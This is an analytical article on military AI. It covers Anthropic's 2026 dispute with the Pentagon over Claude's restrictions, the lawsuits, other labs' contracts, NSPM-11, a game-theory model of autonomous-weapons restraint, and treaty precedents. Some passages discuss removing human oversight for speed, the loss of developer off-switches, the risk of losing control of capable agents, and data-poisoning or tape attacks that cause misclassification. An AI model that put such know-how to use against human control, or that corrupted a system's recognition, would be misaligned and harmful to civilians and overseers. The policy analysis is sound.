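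Unlike the students in the laboratory, targeting officers are trained and make decisions with lives at stake. But if officers did no better, and 100 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, about 65 of those 100 would pass human review. Training probably helps. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. They reported in 2024 that deference to AI was greatest among people who knew a little about it and levelled off among those who knew more.

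In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said that during the war in Gaza they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it used the program to decide whom to attack and said that its analysts examined each target independently. No outsider has been able to establish which account is right, and there is no comparable public evidence about American officers using Claude.

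An army could test how well its officers catch mistaken targets. During exercises, it could mix false targets in with real ones and count how many of the false targets the officers reject. If they miss many, it could give them more time or show them the original images and reports before the model's recommendation. A contract that only requires a person to approve each strike would not require the test or these changes.

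### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defence users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

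In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

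The weapons restriction resembles a combination ban applied to a single activity, killing. It kept a general-purpose model from acting alone in lethal warfare but did not affect narrow weapons such as the Harpy. According to the Congressional Research Service, Amodei said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's leading models were too unreliable to power them. Anthropic's permission for offensive cyber operations is harder to reconcile with a combination ban, because the best AI hackers are so general.

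Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. After it handed over the finished model, it could not see the military's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. The restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use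 in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

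### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation in April and upheld it in September by two votes to one.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
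|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
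| Advance notice | Anthropic was entitled to it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The appeals court held that motive is irrelevant under the 2018 law, which it said "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It did not find that Anthropic had planned any sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

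Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a limit written into a supplier's contract is the opposite of a hidden flaw. The wording gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one has "an adversary". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors.

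Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

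The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models before the dispute was settled. Michael said in September that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in Prensa Libre in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's chief technology officer said the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He had good reason to reassure a customer, but nobody has published evidence to the contrary. A final victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

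### A supplier's limit and an elected government

Anthropic's argument from reliability is hard to dismiss because its staff know best how Claude fails. The Pentagon could answer that it tests every new model itself and reviews autonomous weapons. But its leaders can waive that review or rewrite its rules, while a contract term would have stayed in force until both sides agreed to change it.

The argument about surveillance applies even if Claude makes no mistakes. American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant. A shortage of labour used to protect privacy anyway, because an agency with a few hundred analysts could never study such records for millions of people. A model that reads the records cheaply erodes that protection, and a better model erodes it further. A promise to keep to "all lawful uses" therefore gives the public little protection where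 the law has fallen behind.

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. If two or three companies make the best models, their terms of service could become national defence policy without any vote. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon accused the company of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

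That reply is mostly right, since a term agreed in advance does not give the supplier a say in decisions during a battle, but exceptions are harder to handle. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the two restrictions. If that account is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless in an emergency, because an officer with 30 seconds to judge a missile launch would not have time to call the company.

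The Pentagon also worried about depending on one supplier. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government dropped that claim when evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The appeals court accepted a broader form of the concern. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. But a military that refused an update would fall behind gradually, leaving it months to find another supplier. Michael himself called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it.

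Anthropic cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that this also helped to justify the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind, so unpredictability cannot explain why the Pentagon replaced it with other language models.

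The Pentagon's two main arguments support its freedom to buy elsewhere, which Anthropic never contested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Those arguments do much less to justify forbidding an aircraft maker to use Claude in its accounts department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier that takes the business but keeps control over lawful military uses.

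Congress could also exercise elected control by deciding which uses of a general-purpose model are acceptable, rather than leaving that to the defence secretary alone. But the Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of such models or on their reliability, which left open the question Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating.

### What other laboratories accepted

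OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban. According to Scientific American, the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after protests. The terms OpenAI published allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

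The clause in OpenAI's contract forbids very little, because neither US law nor the Pentagon's directive bans autonomous weapons. It restricts OpenAI's models only as far as the Pentagon restricts itself. If Hegseth relaxed the policy, the contract's restriction would loosen too, whereas the one in Anthropic's version would have stayed the same.

OpenAI relied more on controlling where its models run. It said it would supply them only through the cloud, with its own safety systems, and would not install them on weapons. This keeps the models out of jammed drones, which most need autonomy, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot connect to a data centre. It would not stop a cloud model from choosing targets and sending them to drones that still had a link. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked, but he was not a neutral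 judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's customer.

Google's agreement also permits any lawful government purpose, according to an April report in The Information. It says the models are not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work before the ban. By September, officers were using OpenAI's and xAI's models on Maven, according to Vincent.

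Google and OpenAI therefore kept some of the same words as Anthropic but gave up the power to interpret them. The Pentagon will decide whether "appropriate" human oversight means an officer who studies each target for ten minutes or one who decides to launch a swarm.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

On 5 June Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive. The White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

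The memorandum does not mention usage policies, and its effect on them is uncertain. A promise that the supplier cannot enforce, like Anthropic's, is arguably not a "capability" to prevent anything. A right to end the contract after a breach might count as one, and a filter that the supplier runs to block forbidden requests plainly does. A strict reading would therefore restrict technical safeguards like OpenAI's more than the contract terms that caused the dispute. The government could avoid that result by approving a safeguard in advance if "knowledge and approval" applies to the whole list and not only to modifications, but the wording is ambiguous on that point.

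Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a laboratory cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. A supplier whose model no competitor could match might therefore keep a disputed limit on its use, but only as long as agency heads kept granting waivers.

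The other provisions make such a waiver less likely. Agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. They may also customise commercial models, adapt open-source ones or build their own. If the Pentagon runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers, no supplier can withdraw it.

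Much of this has a sound military reason, since an army should not discover in the middle of a war that a company can switch off its maps. But the rule against outside switches also removes a possible safeguard, similar to the permanent off-switch in Aguirre's scheme. Under NSPM-11, a developer that saw its model behaving dangerously in military use could warn the Pentagon but could not shut the model down. Any switch would be controlled by the Pentagon, the customer that most wants the system to keep running.

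## Whether rivals can keep to a limit that costs them advantage

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude, the Pentagon turned to other companies' models. A country that limits its own armed forces runs a similar risk, because its rivals may field the weapons it gives up. Many people conclude that no tool-only limit can survive in defence.

Rivals probably can't keep to a limit on weapons that bring a large advantage and are easy to hide, such as AI agents that break into foreign networks. The argument that they can't is much weaker for weapons that add little to what a person with good software can already do, or that endanger the side using them.

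### Why agents might beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the general case that agents are likely to be better than tools at both acting and thinking.

The argument about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step takes. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision in a share-trading system, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The overseer holds the software back more as it improves. Branwen sees the same trend in chess. At first, grandmasters who worked with programs chose most of the moves themselves, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

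Branwen thinks war follows the same course. The US Air Force struggles to find enough people to oversee its drones, operational pressure leads the overseers it does have to approve decisions without scrutiny, and the Pentagon gradually moves towards full autonomy to stay ahead of Russia and China.

Amdahl's law implies that removing human approval speeds up some kinds of fighting much more than others. Suppose an officer takes 30 seconds to approve a strike. If the whole process takes four minutes, about the time Ukrainian units using Delta need to go from a sighting to the first artillery fire, removing the officer makes it only 14 per cent faster. If the process takes 40 seconds, as it might in missile defence, removing the officer makes it four times as fast.

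Speed also matters less when the attacker is short of evidence. Branwen writes that nobody wants a drone that reports where Osama bin Laden was an hour ago instead of killing him on sight. But American officials studied bin Laden's compound for months and were still unsure he was there when President Obama ordered the raid in 2011, so a faster decision would not have helped them.

Branwen argues that an agent learns more than a tool trained on a fixed set of data because it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to try next. An agent can also do anything a tool can by reporting its answer and taking no further action, so in principle it should never do worse. For this to hold, Branwen adds, the agent must have enough data to learn when acting does not help. Armies rarely have such data because they cannot stage thousands of real wars for a system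 to learn from, and the enemy changes its decoys and jamming as soon as it sees what works.

A weapon can also benefit from an agent without being one. A developer can let an agent choose training data and run experiments in a laboratory, then give the army a small program that only recognises lorries. A combination ban might forbid the agent in the laboratory, but a ban on autonomy in weapons would be no harder to keep.

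A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, adds a weaker argument. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person has, including the tool. A commander who asked planning software how to hold a long front with few soldiers might well be told to let the software direct the drones. The commander could refuse, but would have to give up the plan the software rated best.

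Branwen accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the danger of an enemy hacking a whole fleet of drones could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Whether these obstacles can outweigh that pressure depends on how much autonomy harms the side that uses it.

### Two states and one weapon

A simple game shows how large that cost must be. Two rival states each decide whether to field an autonomous weapon or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3 points. If both field it, neither gains an advantage and each gets 2. If only one fields it, that state gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Any state that fields the weapon also loses c points, the cost of accidents, friendly fire and loss of control. The table gives one state's score.

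| | Rival restrains | Rival fields |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Field | 4 − c | 2 − c |

If the rival restrains, fielding is the better choice when 4 − c is more than 3, which means c is below 1. If the rival fields, fielding is the better choice when 2 − c is more than 0, which means c is below 2.

If c is below 1, each state does better by fielding the weapon, whatever the other does. Both then get 2 points or less, although both could have got 3. This is a numerical version of Branwen's argument. Goodwill does not solve the problem, because a state gains by fielding the weapon even if it is certain that its rival will not.

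If c is between 1 and 2, each state wants to do what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual fielding are both stable. Which one results depends on how much the states trust each other. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, restraint scores 3p on average, while fielding scores p(4 − c) + (1 − p)(2 − c), or 2p + 2 − c. Restraint is therefore better if p is greater than 2 − c. A state must be more than 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint if c is 1.2, but only more than 20 per cent sure if c is 1.8.

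If c is above 2, restraint pays even against a rival that fields the weapon, and no treaty is needed.

Real states may also face different costs. Suppose one state has a cost of 0.5 because it cares little about mistakes, and its rival has a cost of 1.5. The careless state will field the weapon whatever its rival does. The careful state would have preferred mutual restraint, but because the careless one fields the weapon, it gets 0.5 by fielding and 0 by holding back, so it fields too.

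Harm to other people counts toward c only as far as a government cares about it. If a weapon kills foreign civilians, or starts an accidental war that also ruins the rival, the state that fielded it may bear only part of the damage. A government can therefore decide that a weapon is worth fielding even though it leaves the world worse off, which is the main reason to want a treaty.

### How much autonomy costs its user

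Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, explained in April 2026 why weapons based on machine learning may carry high risks. Older automatic defences such as the Patriot follow written rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why they failed. A trained model can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from American operations in Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added images from there.

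An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. ARI cites experiments in which a few strips of tape led software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and warns that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that a weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. It adds that autonomy is most useful when a fight is very fast or the communications link is cut, when nobody can catch the weapon's errors.

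The outcome of the game depends on how large these costs are relative to the advantage. Fielding the weapon alone is worth only one point more than mutual restraint, so a weapon with a small military advantage can have a high c even if it rarely fails. Nobody has measured these values, so the ranges below are rough judgements based on the cases in Ukraine and elsewhere.

| System | Advantage over keeping a person in charge | Cost to the user | Likely range of c |
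|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic defence of a ship or base | Large when seconds count | Small if few friendly aircraft are near | Below 1 |
| Drones that choose targets near the front | Small, because target lock gives most of the accuracy | Friendly fire, decoys | Above 1 |
| Drones that choose targets far behind enemy lines | Larger, because links fail | Mostly falls on civilians | Below 1 for a careless state |
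| AI agents that attack foreign networks | Large | Small, since a failed attack loses one target | Below 1 |
| AI agents that repair military networks without approval | Moderate | Could shut down the army's own headquarters | 1 to 2 |
| Orbital interceptors that fire automatically | Large | Rare, but could include nuclear war | Very uncertain |

Few people object to automatic defences for ships and bases, so it hardly matters that states will not give them up. Network attacks are a much more serious problem for supporters of tool-only limits, because the general-purpose agents they most want to restrict give attackers an advantage.

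Leaders can easily underestimate a danger that arises rarely but could be catastrophic. If Aguirre and Bengio are right that people could lose control of highly capable general agents, c is far above 2 for such systems and no state would gain by building them. But a president who doubts this will act as if c were below 1. More trust between rivals would not help then, but better evidence about the danger might.

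The advantage a state gives up by keeping to the limit also changes over time. Amodei's objection that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons weakens as the model becomes more reliable. A state that holds back only because the technology fails too often will probably start using it once it works.

### What hidden cheating changes

An agreement can survive even when c is below 1 if a cheat is likely enough to be caught. Suppose two states have agreed not to field the weapon and one secretly does. With probability q, the other finds out in time to field its own, and the cheat gets 2 − c points. Otherwise the cheat gets 4 − c. On average it gets 4 − c − 2q, which is less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement if q is greater than (1 − c) ÷ 2. If a state loses no points by fielding the weapon (c = 0), the chance of detection must be over 50 per cent. If c is 0.5, it need only be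 over 25 per cent.

Even 25 per cent may be hard to reach for autonomy in weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot detect a software setting that soldiers can change at any time. No army would willingly show a rival its targeting software, since the rival would learn how to fool it. Wreckage is more useful as evidence, as it was after the Zaporizhzhia attack, but Russia could encrypt the computer in its next drone.

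When c is between 1 and 2, a state gains nothing by cheating on a rival that restrains itself, but secrecy can still undermine restraint through fear. If neither state can see what the other is doing, each trusts the other less, and p may fall below the level that restraint requires.

A state can reduce that fear by keeping tested designs ready to field within weeks, so that a rival's cheating would hurt it less. Suppose this raises the score for restraining alone from 0 to 1. Against a rival that fields, fielding then scores higher than restraint only if 2 − c is more than 1, so c must be below 1. If c is above 1, restraint scores higher whatever the rival does. But the same preparations would also let the state cheat sooner, and the rival may take them for a plan to do so.

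### Blinding lasers, submarines and landmines

States have often tried to give up a useful weapon or a way of using it, with mixed results.

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban has held well, and there is no public evidence that any army has since used such weapons on a large scale. Some governments had been close to doing so before the ban. China had offered a blinding laser for sale, and the United States was developing a portable laser that could damage eyes, which it cancelled as the talks ended.

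Armies gave up little by forgoing blinding lasers, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead. They kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can injure eyes by accident. Governments also feared that thousands of their own soldiers would come home blind. In the game's terms, the advantage was small and the expected harm was large, so restraint was easy to sustain.

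The rules for submarines failed within a few years. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. All the major naval powers, including Germany, accepted the protocol.

On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and killed more than 100 people. Germany had ordered its captains to follow the rules but dropped the restrictions in stages over the following months. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and give a warning. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks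 on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 London protocol on submarine warfare, but did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

A submarine survives by staying hidden, and it has no room for the crew of a ship it sinks. The 1936 protocol allowed navies to keep their submarines but forbade them to use concealment, the one quality that made the vessels effective. A rule that a person must approve every attack would likewise take away the advantage of a drone or mine built to work without a communications link. States might sign such a rule in peacetime, but the protocol's history suggests that they would abandon it early in a major war.

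The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines is the closest precedent, because it in effect bans autonomy in one kind of weapon. It forbids mines that explode when a person touches or approaches them, but allows mines that a soldier sets off by command. More than 160 countries joined and together destroyed over 55 million stored mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

The Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines held for over 25 years without the United States, Russia or China, mainly because most of its members did not expect to need mines. After 2022 Russia laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and Russia's neighbours began to consider how they would stop an invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, which cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, moved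 to suspend its obligations.

These countries had kept the treaty well, but they came to fear the game's worst outcome, in which a state restrains itself and its rival does not. Most members remain in the treaty and millions of mines no longer exist, so these countries' departure does not show that the treaty was useless. The departure does suggest that a ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would be least secure along Russia's borders, where such weapons are most likely to be used.

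### A five-second minimum

A limit is more likely to last if it takes away little military advantage and makes exceptions where it would take away a lot. ARI proposes such a limit, which Congress could add to its plans for the 2027 defence bill. It would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system used lethal force. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt, and an operational commander could waive the rule if a mission required it, provided Congress was notified.

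A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres in five seconds, which rarely matters in an attack on a lorry. A Geran-4 at full speed covers about 700 metres in that time, which might matter a great deal to a gun crew with six seconds to react. The exclusion is meant for cases like that. An army loses so little by waiting five seconds that it can adopt the rule whether or not its rivals do, and nobody has to inspect anyone's software.

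The rule's weakness is that five seconds is very little time to judge a target. ARI argues that people can hardly grasp a situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. It relies partly on a 2017 experiment by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, in which 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting between one and 20 seconds and then reconstructed them. Their memory of the cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their sense of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20. Deciding whether a vehicle is military is a different task and may well take longer.

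ARI also cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as examples of what happens when crews have ten seconds or less. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, 12 times the proposed minimum, and still made the mistake. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited longer, so the case still supports giving people time. ARI accepts that, besides time, operators need training, displays that show why the machine recommends a target, and commanders who expect them to question it.

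Most officers who approve targets already take longer than five seconds, so the rule would hardly affect them. It would mainly affect weapons that attack without human approval, such as a drone that hunts without a radio. These would need a waiver, which a commander in the field could grant, whereas only the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review under the Pentagon's directive. In a long war, commanders might waive the rule routinely, but they would have to give reasons for removing the person. Now, a developer can often treat the person as an unnecessary delay.

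ARI wants human approval to be the norm, but a loosely worded law could let the weapon fire unless someone objects within a five-second "decision window." If 100 drones found targets at once and their windows ran simultaneously, a single operator would have a twentieth of a second for each. Congress could prevent this by requiring that an operator approve each target and have a separate five seconds to decide on it.

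ARI's second proposal would require that, before the Pentagon buys a system, the supplier document its training data, the known ways it fails, and the uses it has not been certified for. This would do more than a time limit to prevent failures like Maven's in Ukraine, because an operator with five seconds cannot tell that a model was never trained on data from the local landscape.

### Limits on targets, places and generality

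Other proposals restrict what an autonomous weapon may attack and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) published a working paper in August on what a treaty should contain. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users cannot predict. It would limit other autonomous weapons to certain kinds of target, areas and periods, and to situations such as those where no civilians are present. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for similar bans, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

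Limits on what a drone may hit and where are easier to check after an attack than a rule requiring human approval. Investigators can see what was hit, but they can't tell from the damage whether a person approved the strike. One wrong strike could be an accident, but 20 strikes on petrol stations in different towns would be hard to pass off as accidents.

How much military advantage a state gives up depends on the limit. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have little effect on air defence or naval warfare. It would have more effect on an army that wanted drones to hunt infantry by themselves, though drone pilots already do this well near the front. An army could also evade the ban by targeting lorries and disregarding the drivers. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate hinder an attacker more when the targets are moving far behind the front, where autonomy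 helps most.

A limit on generality would let armies keep nearly every autonomous weapon used in Ukraine, so they would have much less reason to resist it. ARI gives this approach some support by arguing that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into new military settings, not autonomy itself.

Very large training runs are also harder to hide than a drone's settings. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training, 100,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the cap. A data centre of that size draws well over 100 megawatts, and a rival could notice its power lines, its cooling equipment and the purchase of the chips. Newer chips need less time, so such runs will become harder to detect.

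But a cap on training doesn't restrict models that already exist. An army could adapt an open-weight model for cyber attacks on modest hardware in an ordinary office. It would gain a large advantage, and a rival would have almost no chance of detecting the work. A limit on generality is therefore easy for armies to accept in drones but very hard to accept in cyber operations.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

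The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an agreement, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September the group agreed on a text that defines these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final report as heavily watered down, but notes that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

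In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for a strict mandate for experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft. The United States preferred to let each country impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Guardian, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The decision came at a conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) puts more weight on Russia's objections, which an all-night session failed to overcome. The conference instead told states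 "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reports that they have two years to draft it.

Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's disappointment seems better founded, because although states can now begin drafting, Russia and the United States can still veto the draft, and both have strong reasons to avoid committing themselves.

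Supporters could write a separate treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s after talks in the same forum fell short. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, Edwards reports. Such a treaty could discourage sales and make autonomous attacks on people less respectable. It would not bind the armies furthest ahead, and members that border Russia might leave it for the same reasons they left the landmine treaty.

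An understanding between the leading military powers would matter more, but it is not clear that one exists. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, in 2024 the White House published a statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

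Bessent's description is as vague as the claim that a human is always in the loop, and would allow almost any weapon. An unwritten promise could still help with weapons that each side would limit if it trusted the other to do the same, such as interceptors in orbit that might start a nuclear war by mistake. It would do little to stop either country from using AI agents in the other's networks, where cheating brings an advantage and the victim may not notice for months.
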